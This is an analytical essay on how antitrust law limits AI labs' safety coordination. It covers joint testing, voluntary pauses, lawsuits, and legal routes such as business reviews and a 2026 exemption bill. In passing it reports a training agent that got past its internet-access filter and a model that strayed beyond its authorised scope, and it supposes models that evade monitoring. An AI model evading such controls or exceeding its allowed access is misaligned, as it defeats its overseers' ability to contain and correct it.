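Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, makes a similar case in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He argues that the labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. He may have an interest in this conclusion, since companies that took those routes would need lawyers. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to its own panel of antitrust specialists in November, they disagreed with one another. Since even specialists with no AI model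 to sell disagree, the doubts of the labs' lawyers are probably sincere.

### What the labs did together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. To make the tests informative, each lab relaxed some of its usual external safeguards for the other.

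On questions designed to test whether models make things up, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but got more wrong. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. Under a rule like IEEE-ISTO's, which bars complaints about individual firms, members could not have discussed unflattering findings like these at a meeting. The labs instead worked directly with each other and published the results.

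The two labs' tests of each other's models count against the ideas that the law forbids all safety cooperation and that rivals will never help one another. They are weaker evidence on the excluded subjects, because the models were already on sale and neither lab learned anything about the other's launch plans. A test of unreleased models would show much more about how far the labs' lawyers and executives will let them go.

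In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing and benchmarking. The labs could therefore separate safety work from competition that month, at least for models sold to the public.

Antitrust law also does little to explain who belongs to the Forum. SpaceXAI has never joined, though nothing in the law prevents it, and its chief executive has spent years in litigation with OpenAI. No startups are members either.

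### What the labs did alone

Commercial rivalry does not make restraint impossible, since two labs stopped some work on their own after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

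OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got past the filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. By the end of the month it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in late November the leaders of both companies were citing these voluntary pauses in their separate calls for tighter rules.

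The pauses show that antitrust law did not prevent a worried lab from stopping, and that competition leaves some room for restraint. How much room is unclear, because each pause followed something that had gone wrong at the lab itself, when continuing would have been embarrassing and might have led to costly litigation. The August pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its large training run. There is no known case yet of a lab pausing for six months because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

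The best evidence for rivalry is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic gave competition as the reason, and antitrust law was irrelevant because the pledge involved no agreement with anyone.

If labs cannot keep a promise to pause when rivals race ahead, an antitrust exemption that only let them talk would not be enough, because any lab could still leave the agreement once staying in hurt its business. But antitrust law still does harm by blocking a coordinated pause, one possible solution to the problem rivalry creates. A lab that gives up restraint because its rivals won't match it is the kind of lab that might accept a joint pause.

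### The subscribers' suit

The labs' lawyers can now point to a real lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They allege that the labs made their agreement mainly in the public exchange on 12 September, which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also joined. According to the Los Angeles Times, the subscribers claim they are harmed because slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

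The plaintiffs object that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in the fuller Associated Press text. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

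The court has not decided whether there was an agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural and gives little indication of how the main claim will fare.

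The suit supports the view that legal risk is real and comes at least as much from private plaintiffs as from the government. The plaintiffs needed only a set of public posts and the July statement by lab employees. The use of that statement as evidence would worry any careful lawyer, because it was an appeal for government action, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to such appeals.

The complaint is much weaker evidence that technical cooperation is legally risky. The reported allegations concern public calls to slow down, not the Forum's exchange of information about flaws and threats. Three of the Forum's six members (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) are not defendants, and one defendant, SpaceXAI, is not a member. A lawyer who read the complaint could reasonably tell engineers to keep sharing vulnerabilities but avoid discussing release dates.

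The labs also face legal risk for not slowing down. On 12 November, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The suit isn't about collusion, but it means that legal departments can't treat staying silent and moving fast as the legally safe choice, which weakens the excuse that the lawyers would never allow a slowdown.

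No government appears to have brought a case against cooperation on AI safety in the three years since the Forum's founding. This should give some comfort to members who share technical information. It is weaker evidence about the excluded subjects, because members may have avoided anything an enforcer would want to challenge.

### The cybersecurity comparison

Companies had a similar problem with cyber threats a decade earlier. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share threat information because their advisers had told them that sharing with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies responded that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a roadblock to legitimate sharing. At least one official finding therefore shows that lawyers' caution was holding back cooperation that the enforcers considered legal.

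In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, that it did not intend to challenge a proposed exchange of cyber threat information among energy companies. Other companies' lawyers were still worried fourteen years later, so a favourable answer to one group evidently does little to reassure others.

The 2014 statement did not settle the matter either. Twenty months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share certain threat information or help one another for cybersecurity purposes. The Just Security contributors think the Act may have changed little about what was legal but made companies much more certain of it.

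It is hard to tell whether companies then shared more, because official auditors' published figures mostly cover the government's automated system for passing threat indicators, such as malicious internet addresses, between federal agencies and companies. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through this system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, in part because a major federal contributor stopped using it over security concerns. Legal protection was in force throughout, so it was not enough to sustain sharing through the system.

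But the audit's figure is the wrong one for judging an antitrust exemption, because antitrust concerns arise when companies share with one another, which they can do through industry groups without using the federal system. The autumn of 2025 may offer a better test, since the Act lapsed for about six weeks when Congress did not renew it in time. If companies shared noticeably less with their competitors in those weeks, that would be good evidence that the protection matters.

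The comparison also fits some subjects better than others. A bank loses no customers by warning another bank about a malicious address, so removing the legal doubt could be enough to get it to share the warning. A lab that reports an attack on its safeguards is in much the same position. A lab that agrees to hold back a finished model gives up revenue every week, and no statement from the Justice Department would change that. If the cybersecurity measures worked at all, guidance would probably help with threat reports, and perhaps with distillation, but do little by itself to bring about a pause.

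### The missing records

The documents that could show how much the exclusions bind, including the agendas and minutes of the Forum's meetings, are private. Even the minutes would not include proposals that lawyers struck out beforehand or that researchers never sent for review.

A count of refusals would be more useful. A lab could record every exchange with a competitor that its staff proposed over a year, and the reason for each failure. Those records would show how many proposals failed because of antitrust objections, rather than concerns about trade secrets or lack of interest. The lab could publish the totals without revealing the proposals. Labs that want an antitrust exemption have a good reason to do this, since they are currently asking lawmakers to take the size of the problem on trust.

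Requests for Justice Department review would also be useful evidence. A company can describe a planned collaboration and ask whether the department would challenge it, but it isn't publicly known whether any lab has done so for AI safety work. The department publishes a request only when it replies, so one could be pending. The Just Security contributors argue that the process takes months and is too slow for urgent work. That objection is fair for a newly discovered flaw, but not for a standing arrangement such as regular joint testing. If a lab has complained about uncertainty since 2023 and never requested a review, it would need to explain why.

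The subscribers' suit may produce the best evidence. If it reaches discovery, the plaintiffs will look for messages showing that the labs agreed to slow down. The same messages could show whether executives wanted to cooperate and lawyers stopped them, or whether nobody wanted to. Legal advice is normally confidential, but a company that relies on it as a defence may have to hand it over. A dismissal or an early settlement would keep most of this private.

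## Legal routes for discussing the excluded subjects

Labs that want to discuss release dates, thresholds or customers have several lawful ways to do it. Some require only a letter or a filing, but these leave other parties free to sue. Most of the routes with the widest protection require Congress to act.

### Justice Department business review

A company can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration, but the reply, called a business review letter, gives only the department's current intentions. The department can change its mind, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless. The FTC offers advisory opinions with similar limits.

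This procedure would suit regular joint testing of unreleased models, or a shared list of accounts closed for fraud. It might also cover a promise by two labs not to release the models they are testing together. The department would be very unlikely to approve a general agreement to slow down. It publishes its letters, so a refusal would also help any plaintiff who later sued over a similar plan.

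Labs can't describe a joint plan in an application without first discussing it. They could reduce the risk of that discussion by having a neutral tester draft the proposal and outside lawyers negotiate it, and by ensuring that nobody acts on it until the department replies.

Reviews often take months, but the Justice Department can move faster. On 24 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it and the FTC promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On 4 April the department cleared a plan by medical distributors to cooperate on supplies of protective equipment. That was an easier case than an AI slowdown, since the distributors wanted to supply more. But the agencies could set the same deadline for AI safety requests without a new law. One of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel suggested "prompt (!) responses"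 to such requests.

### Agency guidance

Guidance would explain how the agencies treat a whole class of cooperation, so each lab would not have to ask. Just Security lists several organisations, including the research institute RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, that urged the agencies to cover AI security in their 2026 inquiry into competitor collaborations. The Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies could put out a short statement on AI, like their 2014 statement on cyber threats, without waiting to replace the guidelines they withdrew.

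Such a statement would help most with threat reports, detecting distillation, and shared ways of measuring capabilities. It could include borderline examples. For instance, the agencies might allow labs to compare published thresholds and explain how they test for them, but warn them not to promise one another what they will do when a model crosses one. The statement could not make a naked agreement to pause lawful, because the agencies cannot change Section 1.

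Most of the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One expert preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when it becomes outdated. That is a drawback for a lab that has relied on the guidance, which also would not bind private plaintiffs.

### The cooperative research act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production and standards bodies, requires courts to judge genuine joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. These protections cover private and state claims as well as federal ones, and members can start work without waiting for approval.

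Labs could use the Act to build a shared alignment laboratory or run a joint testing program, but it would do little for the excluded subjects. Its definition of a joint venture leaves out most agreements that restrict how members market their own products or that limit their research outside the venture. Two labs could get protection for a joint study of deceptive behaviour in models, but not for a promise to stop training their own models until the study ended. They would have to defend that promise separately as ancillary to the study.

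Holland & Knight describes the Act's protection for pacing agreements as only partial. The Just Security contributors say that formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving work on AI risks.

### Asking the government for a rule

Competitors may lobby together for a law that restricts competition, even if they stand to gain from it. The Supreme Court established this in Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), a case about railroads that campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. The protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, applies to federal, state and private antitrust claims. Labs don't have to file anything to use it, and it covers every excluded subject, so they could jointly ask Congress to set a minimum testing period, a capability threshold or a rule on whom they may serve.

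Labs that agree on a proposed 90-day rule must still decide independently how to test until the rule becomes law. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected the lawyers' lobbying for higher fees from antitrust liability, but not their boycott. Labs that paused together to pressure Congress would have the same problem.

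The lobbying must also be aimed at the government. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Many states and cities routinely adopted the code as law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the association as a legislature. The same reasoning would apply to a threshold adopted by the Frontier Model Forum, even if regulators were likely to copy it.

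Lobbying can still be used as evidence. In United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), the Supreme Court allowed judges to admit it, within limits, to show the purpose and character of other conduct. This helps explain how the subscribers can cite the lab employees' July statement without challenging the employees' right to make it. Labs could reduce the risk by keeping a written record of what they plan to ask for and not discussing their own schedules.

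The doctrine gives labs the most freedom they have under current law, but they do not seem to use it fully. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules (Grande, 2026). A joint draft would show lawmakers which terms both companies could accept.

### Talks convened by the government

A government official's presence at a meeting does not make an agreement between companies lawful. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to prop up petrol prices partly by arguing that government officials had known about it. The Supreme Court said that companies gain no immunity when officials have "winked at" a scheme or tacitly approved it. An official could still help by keeping the discussion to an agreed subject and recording what the companies said.

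The government already has several channels for such talks. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked labs to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, and told agencies to set up a classified process for testing them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By late July the White House had shared draft standards with the labs for comment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It had also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI systems discover. In October a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation and that industry be convened to work on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

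The voluntary review gives no antitrust immunity, but a lab acting alone hardly needs it, because each lab deals separately with the government and can take part without any agreement with its rivals. If two labs agreed with each other to submit their models for 90 days, the review would not protect that agreement.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, does not protect the companies from antitrust law either. It is voluntary, and a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing an accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms carry little antitrust risk, since a company can hire an auditor without slowing its work. But the accord does not permit labs to discuss launch dates with each other.

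One existing law, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, lets the government bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement that helps with national defence. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably work. Companies that follow the rules gain a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure for a medical supplies agreement that took effect in August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency.

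A slowdown would fit awkwardly under a law that governments normally use to increase supply. Labs could argue that powerful cyber weapons threaten critical infrastructure, since the Act's definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure. But the government would have to start the process, and Koenig reported that by October the Trump administration was calling the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging".

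The administration has also considered a new watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This could matter more than another round of talks, because such a body might be protected from antitrust law. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. An AI watchdog with similar statutory backing might be able to give the labs a say in setting binding testing periods. A watchdog created by the White House alone would probably lack that protection.

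### Amodei's request for a waiver

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed three steps for pacing AI development. Labs would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. He wanted companies to set standards together while governments worked on legislation, because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

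The antitrust request belongs to the second step. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and a footnote suggested government mediation or waivers. The firm lists what labs might coordinate on, including capability checkpoints, training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI systems. A waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" could therefore cover almost every excluded subject except price, though its wording is narrow.

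It is unclear who could grant this waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but neither has a general power to cancel a subscriber's right to sue. The labs' main problem is that a conversation becomes evidence of an agreement if they later slow down at the same time, and only a statute could reliably prevent that. Amodei's request would therefore need either an official process such as section 708 or an act of Congress.

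### The July 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced such a bill seven weeks before the essay, with a companion in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) defines six risks that companies could work together to reduce:

1. A hostile state steals, distils, weaponises or develops an AI model in a way that seriously threatens national security. The states are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
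2. AI substantially helps somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health and safety.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, contain it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
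6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four states.

The bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance about a covered risk, and companies that agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Protecting these agreements would reopen discussion of release dates, deployment decisions and responses to capability thresholds. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, describes the agreements more narrowly, as delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models. It adds that companies could coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

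Before a coordinated delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or a reply, so two labs could file and stop training on the same day. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, and the government could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Customers might never learn that the labs had agreed to wait. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the department to publish each notice once the danger has passed.

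The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The purpose would still count as exclusive if only an insubstantial part of the action had another purpose. A company receiving information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit the use of that information for anything else.

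Suppose two labs file a notice and stop training for 60 days after finding that their newest models can evade monitoring. A subscriber sues, and the labs' messages show that their finance departments were pleased to save $200 million each. An incidental saving should not defeat the defence, but the subscriber would argue that saving money was part of the purpose. The labs would probably have to hand over their messages and might have to go to trial. The bill would therefore improve their chances of winning, but they would still have to pay for a lawsuit.

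Distillation makes this difficulty worse. Every lab that stops a distiller also protects its own revenue, so a court that read "exclusive" strictly could deny protection for cooperation that the sponsors plainly wanted. The bill's defenders could answer that a company's purpose differs from the benefits it expects, but judges would have to separate the two case by case.

The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the attorney general showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The government could argue, for example, that a long American pause would let Chinese developers take the lead. An administration that opposes pauses could therefore challenge one even if the labs' motives were good.

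The bill's limits on price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information apply only to information sharing, although the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents them as strict guardrails for the whole exemption. A coordinated delay would only have to meet the good-faith and exclusive-purpose tests. Labs would fail those tests if they used a delay to raise prices, but the same clause should cover both kinds of cooperation. The bill would then need to say whether labs may jointly give early access only to trusted partners, which resembles a boycott.

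The exemption would apply to federal antitrust law, including private suits, and to state antitrust laws that do not conflict with it. It might also make a joint pause easier to enforce, because a court might refuse to enforce an agreement that violated antitrust law. If the pause were lawful, the labs could include in the contract a penalty for leaving early and sue over a breach.

### The defence bill

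Congress passes a defence authorisation bill almost every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered an earlier version of the exemption as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covered the same broad risks but gave enforcers more control. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could have removed the protection if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or in an otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive way.

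The June amendment also protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, whereas the July bill expressly allows companies to enter into agreements, which makes it more useful to labs that want a binding pause. The July bill also removes the FTC's role.

Semafor reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The headline's "sought" suggests that they did not keep it, but no record of the final outcome has been found. The separate Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, 2026, *S. 5105 (119th)*), and no later action has turned up. Unless the defence bill includes the exemption, labs that agree to slow down still have only the ordinary antitrust defences.

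### Ferguson's objection and the replies

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected to combining new regulation with an antitrust exemption three days after Amodei's essay. The Indian Express reported him saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both at once. He did not name Anthropic. He was giving a personal opinion and said that Trump would set federal AI policy, so his remarks did not commit the FTC to opposing anything.

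Lawmakers and smaller companies raised similar concerns, according to PYMNTS. One member of the Chamber's panel warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety.

The bill's supporters reply that its exemption is narrow. Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division earlier in Trump's second term, accepted that sharing information among rivals can harm competition but called the exemption well crafted to minimise that risk. The Just Security contributors note that smaller developers could use it too. That matters more for threat reports than for coordinated delays, since a startup without a frontier model has none to delay. Google endorsed the bill and was the only frontier lab on the sponsors' list of supporters.

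OpenAI's Chris Lehane and several antitrust experts have argued that safety talks need no exemption, and some of the experts pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. This argument is convincing for reports of software flaws but not for a joint pause. One panel member who rejected an exemption wanted AI to be regulated in advance instead, because the major developers lacked the incentive to protect the public.

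Ferguson's objection is much weaker against regulation alone. If the law set the waiting period, the labs would not need permission to agree on one, so lawmakers could slow the labs down without granting the exemption. An exemption alone would let outsiders overtake the labs that paused. Congress could also reduce the danger by making any exemption temporary, ending once a legal rule took effect.

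### A legal mandate

Amodei's sequel, published on 30 November 2026, moved in this direction. His recap of the September plan describes democratic governments and industry working together on the pace of AI, but does not repeat the request for a waiver. Instead, he outlines a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing of the frontier. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote, as quoted in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

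Under the speed limit, every frontier lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The rule applies to internal use, so a lab could still sell the model during the wait. If a lab develops a new generation every six months and can make no progress without its newest model, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight months, and a 90-day wait to about nine. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add at most about 8% to the cycle.

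Amodei also wants the law to stop labs from training or deploying a model that has passed set capability thresholds until its safeguards have improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Together, the two rules would settle much of what labs cannot agree on among themselves without antitrust risk. A lab that obeys a binding rule has made no agreement with its rivals, so it is protected against federal, state and private antitrust claims.

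That protection would not cover agreements about exceeding the law's requirements. If the law required a wait of at least 60 days, the labs could not lawfully agree that nobody would wait longer, much as the German carmakers could not lawfully agree on how far to exceed the emissions standard. Amodei's law also would not protect labs from other lawsuits. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him arguing that companies that obey AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care.

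To check compliance, regulators would need a legal right to see training records and a clear definition of exempt work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical reply to the essay, points out that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's 14-day wait, and that the wait exempts safety and security work, with the company itself deciding what counts. A 90-day rule with the same exemption would be easy to evade, since research on making a model follow instructions can also make it more capable. thezvi supports embedded evaluators but reports that labs have not given them the full access the labs had promised.

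Several bills would create parts of this system. According to MLex's *US House lawmakers introduce law to establish oversight of advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan announced in July, would set up a national framework for the most advanced models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside organisations would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate. The representatives' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included fines of up to $1 million a day. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported that it would also have renewed the antitrust protection for sharing information about cyber threats.

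The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An order to every lab with a similar model would act as a coordinated pause without any agreement among the labs. The bill would also give one department great power over a few companies, so it would need clear grounds for an order and a quick way to challenge it in court.

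A mandate is probably the slowest route. Congress took 20 months after the agencies' statement to pass even the 2015 cybersecurity exemption, which imposed no duties on companies. In the meantime, labs could jointly propose the details of a mandate under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

None of the American routes protects a lab from European competition law. The European Commission could still investigate a pause that Congress had exempted if labs carried it out in the EU. Neither the Commission nor the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) appears to have said how it would treat a joint pause. Their July 2024 joint statement with the American agencies, on competition in generative AI, mainly concerned control of chips and data, entrenched firms, and partnerships between large companies and AI developers.

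Both authorities have procedures that labs could try. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. It sent its first two guidance letters in July 2025, one of them about cooperation to speed up the use of electric equipment in ports. In its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, the CMA invites companies to discuss their plans with it in advance. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA will count benefits to all UK consumers, including those who don't buy the products concerned.

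That approach would suit AI safety well, because most people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe are not a lab's customers. But the guidance covers only the environment, and labs cannot assume the CMA would extend it. A lab that sells worldwide would need to consult regulators in Washington, Brussels and London before joining a pause.

### The routes compared

The times in the table are estimates, apart from the filing period under the cooperative research act.

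| Route | Excluded subjects it could reopen | Time needed | Whom it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review | Release promises tied to joint tests; lists of fraudulent accounts | Usually months; days in an emergency | The Justice Department only, which can change its mind |
| Agency guidance | How labs measure thresholds; detection of distillation | Months, if the agencies choose to act | The agencies that issue it, until they withdraw it |
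| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Almost none; mainly joint research and testing | Immediate, with notice within 90 days of signing | Triple damages and per se treatment, in federal, state and private claims |
| Joint petitioning | All of them, as proposals for a law | Immediate | All antitrust claims over the petition, but not over a pause before the law exists |
| Talks convened by the government | Any subject officials raise, though labs cannot safely agree on the riskier ones | Days or weeks; several months under section 708 | Nobody, except under section 708, which gives a defence to federal, state and private claims |
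| The July 2026 bill | Release dates, deployment, thresholds and joint pauses; not prices | Unknown; Congress must pass it | Federal, state and private claims, if the labs prove their defence |
| Legal mandate | Whatever the law itself decides, possibly including waiting periods and thresholds | Probably a year or more | All US antitrust claims over obeying the law |
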